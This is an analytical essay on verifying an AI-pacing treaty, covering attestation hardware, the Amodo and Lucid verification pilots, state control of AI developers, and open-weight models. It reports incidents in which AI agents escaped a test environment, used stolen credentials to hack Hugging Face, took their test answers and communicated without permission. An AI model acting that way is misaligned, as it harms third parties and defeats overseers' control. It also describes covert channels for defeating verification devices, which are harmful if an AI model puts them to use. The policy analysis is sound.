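Commercial chips already come with attestation and confidential computing. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, explains that processors, AI chips and network chips can prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Hardware that can enforce usage limits strict enough for a treaty is much further off. One proposal is to seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that enforces the rules, and to publish that processor's whole design so that both sides can check it. Its supporters have shown little public progress since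 proposing it.

Aarne would extend these separate features to cover a whole data centre. Each component would attest to its own state, and outsiders could also check tamper-evident cameras and entry records. He expects customers and regulators to want this anyway, so companies might pay for much of it before any treaty existed. He says the remaining work is research and, above all, standards, because governments cannot mandate or negotiate over something nobody has precisely specified.

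### Why a rival might not believe the chip

Attestation requires everyone to trust the chipmaker. Anyone who obtained Nvidia's keys could forge reports from Nvidia chips, and China would have to assume that the American government could demand those keys. The United States would have the same doubt about Huawei. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to hold out against foreign governments, "let alone their own". Researchers have also repeatedly broken the protected areas that confidential computing relies on.

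Publishing a chip's design would not prove that the factory had followed it. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

Cankaya's main evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors want a machine that can measure a warhead and report only whether it is genuine. The host fears that the machine will reveal the warhead's design, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to approve a fake. Researchers have worked for three decades on electronics that both sides could trust, but he says they have failed at anything more complex than extremely simple chips. A review he quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities"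 in an electronic system. An AI chip is vastly more complicated than a warhead detector, so he wants researchers to give very low priority to building one that both sides could trust.

Aarne and Cankaya differ partly because they have different users in mind. Aarne starts with customers and regulators, and treats verification between countries as a possible later use. Cankaya assumes that the data centre's owner is a hostile government working with all its companies. His argument is stronger against that opponent, and a treaty between the United States and China should not rest on attestation alone. The nuclear record is weaker evidence against using attestation as an extra layer, since a violator would still have to defeat it. Cankaya accepts seals and signing keys as extra layers.

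### Glass, one-way links and duplicate computers

Cankaya's alternative limits the shared equipment to parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. The simplest optical splitter is made of fused glass fibres and copies a signal without electronics. A data diode lets information travel only one way. In the strictest version, the sender has a laser but no light detector, and the receiver has a detector but no laser. Either side could remove a part at short notice and take it apart in a laboratory.

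Each side would do its own computing on hardware that it trusts, and the optical parts would let it check what the other side's hardware sends. When the verifier's device inside a data centre reports a result, the signal would pass through four steps:

1. The device sends the result as pulses of light, and a splitter gives the owner a copy to check.
2. The owner's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes anything hidden in the shape or colour of the pulses.
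3. That equipment sends the result on in batches or at random times, so that the timing carries no message either.
4. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which confirms that the owner has not altered the result.

Re-running a model's work takes fast AI chips, which the verifier may not trust. Cankaya proposes giving those chips the inputs but not the answer the owner recorded. A small, simple device that the verifier does trust would then compare the chips' answer with the recorded one. A sabotaged chip could not fake a match, because it would not have the recorded answer.

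A dishonest device could still leak one bit each time it deliberately gave a wrong result, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they would accept before investigating. In principle, 128 faults would be enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. Attackers could also rehearse in secret on a replica of the whole system. Cankaya therefore assumes that the equipment will need cameras, sensors or guards around it for the foreseeable future.

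Simple parts may not be enough everywhere. Every splitter weakens the light passing through it, and Cankaya does not yet know whether taps on the links between AI chips would need amplifiers, which would be harder to inspect than fused glass. Turning light into digital data also takes a sophisticated signal processor, and securing the supply of such processors takes years even for one country's own use.

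Other security engineers favour similar components. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that protect AI models from the most capable states, using data diodes and components mathematically proved correct. RAND says developers could build these facilities today with proven technology, but still recommends detailed design and prototypes. The facilities are meant to keep thieves out, whereas a treaty system would also have to give a rival government reliable evidence from inside.

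### Six stages of readiness

A proposal can have the better argument and still be years from use. A treaty drafter can place each mechanism at one of six stages:

1. Paper design: engineers have described how it would work.
2. Bench prototype: it works in a laboratory on tasks that its developers chose.
3. Pilot on working servers: it runs alongside the ordinary work of real users.
4. Independent adversarial test: attackers whom the developer does not control have tried to defeat it, and someone has published the results.
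5. Test by two governments: rival states have each tried to cheat it and to spy through it.
6. Deployment at scale: it covers the data centres that the treaty limits.

A technology's stage depends on its use. Confidential computing is at stage 6 for companies that want to protect data from a cloud provider, but at a much earlier stage for verifying a treaty, where the government that owns the chips may be the attacker.

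### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects that could move mechanisms up these stages. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that records network traffic and re-runs samples of the work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses a method called DiFR to compare answers that may differ slightly because of rounding. This is close to Cankaya's approach. Amodo has not published results from the complete system.

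Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports results for one component, a memory wipe, which fills a machine's memory with checkable data to leave no room for a hidden model. The paper explains that the machine generates the data itself from a short starting value, because sending enough for a whole rack would take two to three hours. An owner could therefore cheat by deleting some of the data and recomputing it when the verifier asked for it.

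To prevent this, Amodo makes each piece of data slow to recompute. The processor in its test performed 40.9 million hashes a second. If the verifier allows a millisecond for each reply, a cheat has time for

40.9 × 10⁶ × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

Recomputing a missing piece takes at least 65,536, so the reply would come too late.

Amodo first tested the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured speeds on server hardware and estimated that wiping a newer Nvidia GB200 tray would take 43 minutes, or about 3 per cent of the tray's time if inspectors did it once a day. Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160, so wiping a tray with 15 terabytes of disks could take more than 24 hours. Data centres might therefore have to keep their disks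 outside the machines that inspectors wipe. Amodo had to correct its first figures because they left out part of a security requirement, which would have been a serious mistake under a treaty.

The start-up Lucid Computing is working on something closer to Aarne's approach. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes equipment for two servers, each with eight H100s, inside a government-funded research institute. The 16 chips match the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Lucid wants to prove where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. A small control board checks each server's firmware before startup and signs the server's power readings, while confidential computing attests to which model is loaded. Other equipment limits network traffic and compares all this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs.

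The institute will attack the system using a plan that Lucid has not seen. It will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data by hidden routes and tamper with the hardware. The parties will agree on how to publish the results before testing begins, and Lucid has promised to publish failures as well as successes. These conditions make the project more informative than a demonstration by a company that chooses its own tests, though the attackers will be working for a cooperative host, not a government with something to hide.

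Lucid's measurable targets include detecting an unauthorised move of the chips, detecting traffic above an approved limit, and estimating computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. On a site with 100,000 H100s, an owner who could exploit that whole margin could hide the equivalent of 10,000 chips' computing, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Lucid also aims to fix every serious vulnerability that the attackers find. The number found will matter too, because a long list of repaired faults would suggest that others remain.

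Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It cannot detect undeclared chips, and nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. The project is due to take 18 months, and Lucid has published a plan but no test results yet.

### Where each mechanism stands

Judged by its use against a hostile owner, no mechanism in the table has publicly reached stage 4:

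| Mechanism | Stage for treaty use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and confidential computing | Bench prototype, entering a pilot | Common in commercial chips; Lucid is adding them to its testbed |
| Usage limits in a sealed box | Paper design | Little public progress since the first proposal |
| Recording and re-running samples | Bench prototype, entering a pilot | Amodo's rack of H200s |
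| Sealed environment for checking secret data | Paper design | Cankaya's working draft |
| Memory wipes | Bench prototype | Amodo's tests; GB200 time estimated, not measured |
| Power monitoring | Bench prototype, entering a pilot | Laboratory tests on single chips; Lucid's testbed |
| Traffic caps | Bench prototype, entering a pilot | An experiment with four chips; Lucid's testbed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Bench prototype | Proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters |

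Some designs have progressed since they were first proposed. Cankaya and colleagues gave only a schematic of their boundary tap, but a project called *Fides* has since produced an open-source software version of a similar tap. Software can be a cheap way to find design mistakes, but it reveals little about whether someone could tamper with the physical device.

Amodo has also graded the 17 engineering tasks its approach requires. According to *Fides*, Amodo rated only four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. Lucid reports that the tasks not on track include physical security, securing the computers that re-run the work, and proving that technicians have installed the taps correctly. Nobody had started adversarial testing of the re-running system. The mathematical methods had advanced much faster than the work of building them into equipment that could withstand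 an attack.

These grades are a reason to be less optimistic than some official assessments. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed the amount, location and use of compute among the things that verifiers could check then or in the near future. That is defensible if it means the checks are technically possible, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know which of them have withstood an attack.

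Forecasts of when the technology will be ready also depend on what "ready" means. Astral Codex Ten says the equipment for Plan A, the proposed US-China agreement, would take one or two years. Harack and colleagues, who include Aarne, expect a few years of serious effort to be enough. If Lucid's 18 months began in mid-2026, they will end around the start of 2028 with a tested system for 16 chips. One or two years therefore looks plausible for a few well-tested prototypes, but too short for two hostile governments to test a system and install it widely, unless they fund a crash programme.

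### Who is doing the work, and who is asking for it

Very few people work on this equipment. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 people attended a workshop on AI treaty verification in Berkeley, which the Future of Life Institute initiated. The attendees included independent researchers and people from companies, universities and think tanks. He calls the field tiny and short of both talent and money. Few funding figures are public, but hardware prices give some idea of the sums involved. Lucid's 16 chips would cost about $500,000 at the 2025 prices in the MIRI draft.

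The workshop's participants also found that the community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. There is some interest, since Chinese researchers helped write *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. But China would have little reason to trust a system that only Western engineers had designed and attacked, however well it performed.

Demand for verification tools grew sharply in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

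On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that automate the development of their successors. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

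The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, endorsed the idea in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked AI companies for a pacing framework that third parties could independently verify (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

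The industry can hardly object to tools that so many of its leaders requested, so this support removes one excuse for inaction. But the core request contains no budget, deadline or list of rules to verify, and engineers need the list as much as the money. Amodo Design says that some tools work for many rules while others can check only one, and asks companies and governments which claims matter most. For example, a method for telling training from inference would solve the wrong problem if negotiators later decided to regulate particular uses of a model.

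### What would count as stalling

A failed test could still advance the work. If the institute's attackers defeat Lucid's system and Lucid publishes how they did it, other engineers can repair or abandon the design. It would be more worrying if the 18 months ended without a published attack, or if Lucid changed the system afterwards and nobody attacked the new version. Similarly, if Amodo still grades the same tasks "not started" a year later, new announcements and funding should not count as progress.

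Growth in the number of chips covered matters too. Going from 16 chips to 100,000 is a 6,250-fold increase. Projects that doubled their coverage every year would need

log₂ 6,250 ≈ 12.6 years,

while a tenfold increase each year would take just under four. Doubling would look like progress in every annual report and still leave a treaty without usable equipment for more than a decade.

Verification hardware can also become less ready as AI chips change. The pilots use H100s and H200s, while developers are installing newer machines with more memory and faster links. A mechanism that worked on the old chips would return to the bench stage for the new ones until someone tested it again. If each round of testing took longer than the gap between chip generations, the equipment would never be ready for the newest chips.

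Companies and institutes can reach stage 4 alone, but stage 5 needs two governments. The United States and the Soviet Union held their joint nuclear measurements fourteen years after signing the treaty they helped bring into force. A similar delay would be far too long for AI, so the parties could tie triggers to the date of a first joint test. That test could start with a handful of chips and one agreed rule. If several mechanisms had withstood independent attacks and neither Washington nor Beijing would take part in such a test, hardware would no longer be the obstacle.

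## Testing whether governments can control their own developers

A monitoring device can show that a forbidden training run has begun, but someone then has to stop it. A treaty gives that duty to states, while companies do most frontier training. To avoid a failure like Pakistan's with the Khan network, a government needs four abilities:

1. Know what its developers are doing, including work they have not announced.
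2. Order them to stop, and get them to obey in time.
3. Keep their models and secrets from leaking to people outside its control.
4. Restrain its own agencies, above all the armed forces and intelligence services.

A government can have power over its developers but little independent knowledge of what they are doing. In 2026, the United States got a company to switch off its two newest models in a single evening, but much of what officials knew about the leading laboratories came from what the laboratories chose to tell them.

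### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, is the best precedent for opening private industry to foreign inspectors. Each member must make the treaty's bans binding on everyone in the country, back them with criminal penalties, and set up a national authority. Companies report if they make or use listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors then visit, with 48 hours' notice for plants handling the more dangerous industrial chemicals and 120 hours' notice for those handling chemicals made in bulk. Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site. The host may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty but must try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

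The United States needed its own law to make this work. The Supreme Court had held in 1978 that safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refuses. One of the Senate's 28 conditions therefore requires officials to obtain an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime, if a company refuses a routine inspection. Under the same condition, a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. The main industry association had supported the treaty, and companies had opened their plants for trial inspections during the negotiations.

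An AI treaty could copy most of this, but it would have to work faster. A large data centre could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in seven hours, so officials would need warrants or the owner's consent in advance. A government could make consent a condition of operating a large cluster. Establishing probable cause for a warrant would be harder, because a tip from a foreign intelligence agency might be too vague to persuade a judge or too secret to show one.

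The American law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. A similar exception in an AI treaty could cover the sites that rivals most want to inspect. The chemical weapons precedent is weakest here, because no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

### What American officials can see

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

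Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, which a treaty body would need in order to know how quickly its compute limits were becoming obsolete.

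The redactions hid this evidence from the public but not from METR, so they do not show that inspectors would be unable to see it. A cancelled check is more worrying. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. A treaty inspector would need to do similar accounting and could not let the company cancel it. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would give inspectors a stronger position than METR had.

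Accurate public statements can still leave officials with the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

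Companies also withhold their strongest models from release, at least for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A regulator that examines models only once they are released will learn about such systems late or not at all.

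Sometimes the company does not know what its models have done either. In the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, two models, one of them unreleased, got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to their test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

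A letter from a member of Congress, Casar (2026), adds that an OpenAI team had noticed the models communicating without permission in late May, but nobody passed the warning up. Anthropic searched its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents, the earliest unnoticed for about three months. A government relying on these companies' reports would not have known about the incidents during that time.

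Officials had few ways to find out more afterwards. Casar complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs he requested, but a letter from one member of Congress does not compel an answer. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, but he had to rely on consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more suitable. It makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summarize for the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

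These laws depend on what counts as an incident. California's definition includes a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although another clause covers some models that deceive their developers. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

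Neither state law lets officials enter a data centre at will or halt a training run. Their main sanction against companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. At the federal level, a Biden administration order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry, to make companies report on their training. The government has since rescinded the order, according to Lawfare.

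### What American officials can stop

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the order after 18 days. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to vetted partners, according to DW.

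This is good evidence that a large American company will obey a sudden order, even one it thinks is wrong. But the order only restricted who could use two finished models, and did not forbid Anthropic to train another. Export-control law governs the transfer of technology to foreigners, and a training run by American staff in an American data centre may involve no such transfer, so a treaty would need a law aimed at training.

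The US Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by the middle of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes many bills and little movement towards enacting them. Under one proposed framework, a federal centre would have to test each frontier model before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the centre could not block the release and that the developer could go ahead if the tests ran late. Another bill, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, would make large developers hire licensed auditors and give the auditors access to company materials. That would give officials more information, but information alone would not let them stop a developer.

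The event that most resembled treaty compliance was a voluntary decision by OpenAI. Casar's letter mentions that the company held back its largest planned training run after the Hugging Face incident while it tested its safeguards. OpenAI could resume the run whenever it was satisfied.

### Leaks, and work the government does in secret

In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. The copying began in May 2022, and Google did not discover it until the end of 2023. Google is skilled in security and still missed this for a year and a half, so a government should not assume that other developers will notice sooner.

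Inspections would increase the number of people who could leak information. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A treaty inspectorate with access to every frontier developer would be a far more attractive target. Crude controls can also drive knowledge abroad. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry whom Kahn quotes, thought the June order would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China.

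The American government's record of restraining its own agencies is mixed. In 2001, journalists revealed that the CIA and the Pentagon had run secret biodefence projects, one of which built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Government lawyers considered this legal under the Biological Weapons Convention, but some outside experts disagreed, and no foreign inspector had been able to judge. A secret military AI training run could lead to the same dispute.

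In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using its AI models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act against the company, as *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains. The Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge granted relief from one label, but the other remained in force as of late August. American courts can therefore restrain an agency, but they take months and may stop only part of its actions.

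### What Chinese officials can see and stop

China already has something close to a licensing system. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a powerful model for internal use without review. This is also the main weakness of American oversight.

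The Communist Party has other means of influence over developers. Party rules require a cell in any organisation with three or more Party members, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. A 2017 law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. These channels would let officials ask developers almost anything, but there is little public evidence that officials use them to monitor training runs, which would also require engineers.

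Chinese regulators can punish companies. In November 2020 they halted the financial firm Ant Group's share offering two days before trading was due to begin. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in June 2021, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. Within days they had its app removed from Chinese app stores, and a year later they fined it about 8 billion yuan. Didi's case shows that enforcement can be harsh, but also that a company may ignore official advice until it is punished, which could be too late to stop a training run.

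Bitcoin mining is a closer test because miners, like AI developers, run racks of specialised chips that use a lot of power. China's central government ordered a crackdown in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell from more than 40 per cent that spring to zero in July, then jumped to about 22 per cent in September. New sites could hardly have appeared so quickly. The researchers thought it more likely that miners had kept operating and hidden their locations behind foreign internet addresses, which also makes the figures rough.

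The comparison is imperfect because mining divides easily among small sites, while most frontier training still favours large ones, and because Beijing would probably try harder to enforce a treaty on superintelligence. But the case undermines the common belief that an order from Beijing is enough to stop an activity. Provinces had earned money from miners and would also earn it from data centres, so they could again have a reason not to enforce a ban.

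Even less is known about how well China's civilian officials can restrain its armed forces. When the military destroyed a satellite with a missile in January 2007, the foreign ministry took twelve days to confirm it, and some American officials suspected that the diplomats had not known about it. The armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, so a promise by a civilian ministry would mean little without the commission's consent.

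| Ability | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Know what developers do | Weak; depends mostly on what companies report | Broad legal access; technical monitoring unclear |
| Order them to stop | Fast for finished models; no clear power over training | Strong against large firms; weaker against scattered sites |
| Prevent leaks | Weak against insiders | Some travel limits reported; little public evidence |
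| Restrain its own agencies | Courts and Congress can act, but slowly | No independent check that outsiders can observe |

### Verifying limits on research

These weaknesses matter more for the ban on research than for the ban on training, because a researcher may need only an ordinary computer. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people can do frontier work. The number who can lead it may be far smaller. David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with "a giant dollar amount of compute".

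Each government would first have to create an agency that identifies these researchers, tells them what the treaty forbids, penalises violations, and takes reports from anyone who makes a forbidden discovery by accident. A ban on publishing algorithms would face a challenge in American courts, which might resist it because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code.

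The treaty body could then interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Interviews are cheap, but they produce many false leads. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 researchers are doing forbidden work, and that an interviewer correctly suspects 80 per cent of them but also wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the others. The interviews would flag

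20 × 0.8 + 19,980 × 0.05 ≈ 1,015 people,

of whom only 16 would be guilty. Investigators could follow up a thousand names, but a government should not punish anyone on this evidence alone. Interviews work better when several people describe the same project and their accounts conflict.

Whistleblowers give more specific leads. If each person on a secret project has an independent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one of them will report it follows the same formula as random checks of a data centre's records. With a 1 per cent chance per person, a project of 150 people has a 78 per cent chance of exposure in a year, and a project of ten has about a 10 per cent chance. But the chance per person could be much lower. If the Soviet biological weapons programme employed an average of 30,000 people in the fifteen years before a defector exposed it, there was one such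 report in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, the 150-person project would have a 0.03 per cent chance of exposure in a year.

The law affects which figure is more accurate. In China, telling a foreign body about a secret AI project could count as espionage, so the treaty would have to oblige every member to make such reports legal. Baker and colleagues would keep the reports narrow and private, which should make it easier for states to agree. Researchers also need another way to earn a living. After the Soviet collapse, the United States and other countries used the International Science and Technology Center to pay former weapons scientists for civilian work, and an AI treaty could fund a similar program.

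Automation could eventually undermine all these methods. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. If AI gains that ability, a few trusted people could direct work that once took hundreds, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer who might report the work. Inspectors would then have to look for the chips running the automated researchers.

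### The case that large firms are easy to control

Only a handful of companies can afford the chips and data centres for frontier training. They have known addresses, bank accounts and executives whom a court can jail, so they should be easy for a government to control. Anthropic's response to the June order supports that view. The statement that more than a thousand of the people in charge signed in July suggests that many of them also want help to slow down together.

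This argument is persuasive for large training runs. If Congress banned them and inspectors monitored the big data centres, American companies would probably comply. But the argument concerns only a government's power to stop work it knows about. That power does not help officials discover what a company is doing with a model it has already trained, and the argument does not apply to a government that wants to do the forbidden work itself. A country's largest companies can also lobby against the law before it passes.

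### The danger of too much control

A government with these powers could use them for other ends. The MIRI team admits that its agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, though it considers the present course more dangerous. An agency that tracks researchers' jobs and movements would help any government that wanted to silence them. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* argues that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has brought closer what safety researchers have long feared, a government demanding AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing.

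The June order shows how hard it is to tell control from abuse when no law sets the rules. Officials justified the order by citing a way around Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and that other companies' models had similar capabilities. Some observers saw the order as a further attempt to punish the company for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The Washington Post reported that members of Congress from both parties asked what analysis had preceded it. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarizes Rozenshtein's legal argument, describes enormous power with no coherent legal framework for using it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it followed a fair and transparent process set out in law.

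Such a process could include warrants, protection for trade secrets and a defined list of what inspectors may look for, as the chemical weapons law does. Baker and colleagues would also confine monitoring to clusters of thousands of chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Confining monitoring to large clusters conflicts with the MIRI draft, whose limit of 16 chips would bring inspectors into universities and small firms. Better algorithms will force that limit lower, and each reduction would extend the state's reach further.

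Safeguards of this kind depend on courts that can rule against the government. The United States has them, but China's courts answer to the Communist Party. An international inspectorate might restrain both governments a little, since its staff could notice officials using treaty powers against critics. But it would have to report this to a council that included both governments.

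## Judging what open-weight models and non-state groups can do

A treaty also assumes that nobody outside its members' control can do what it forbids. Few outsiders have the thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model from scratch, but adapting or using a published model takes far fewer. The assumption is therefore more plausible for a treaty meant to prevent new capabilities than for one meant to keep dangerous groups from getting existing ones.

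### Why nobody can recall a published model

In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in one evening because customers reached the model through services that the company could shut down. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up that power. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that anyone can then copy the model, pass it on and run it where nobody monitors it. The developer can no longer ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Restrictive licences help little because criminals would ignore them. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, attached such a licence to its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

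Even a model of that size needs little hardware to run. If each parameter takes half a byte, Kimi K3's parameters fill 1.4 terabytes. A dozen Nvidia H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold them with room to spare. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the dozen would fall below the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. They could serve a small group, though not a large public.

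Adapting a model is also cheap. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Suppose a group takes a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains it on 100 million tokens of new text, about as much as a thousand books. The run takes

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

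which 16 H100s could supply in about 80 minutes. The MIRI draft's limit on post-training is more than 3,000 times higher. A run of this size may be enough to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI describes as often easy to reverse.

Anyone with a copy of a published model can also use it for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Willison reports that in July 2026 a group of 235 companies signed a letter defending distillation as a widely used technique, while Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". A company can block accounts that collect answers in bulk from a model it runs itself, but it can't stop people from doing the same with a copy on their own machines.

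A developer's best chance to limit misuse therefore comes before release. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for the released version and 33.3 per cent for the earlier Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker could instead use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent. Removing knowledge should still last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the ability back has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

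### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of each major open model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored as high. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the best American open model in December 2026.

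The gap between open and closed models grows again until the next open release. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a closed model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. On a separate Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, against 58 for the best closed model (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, it trailed by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

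Most other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on those whose questions are private. On hacking, AISI found that the best open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Barry used a different set of tests in October and found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*).

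| Source | What it compared | Lag |
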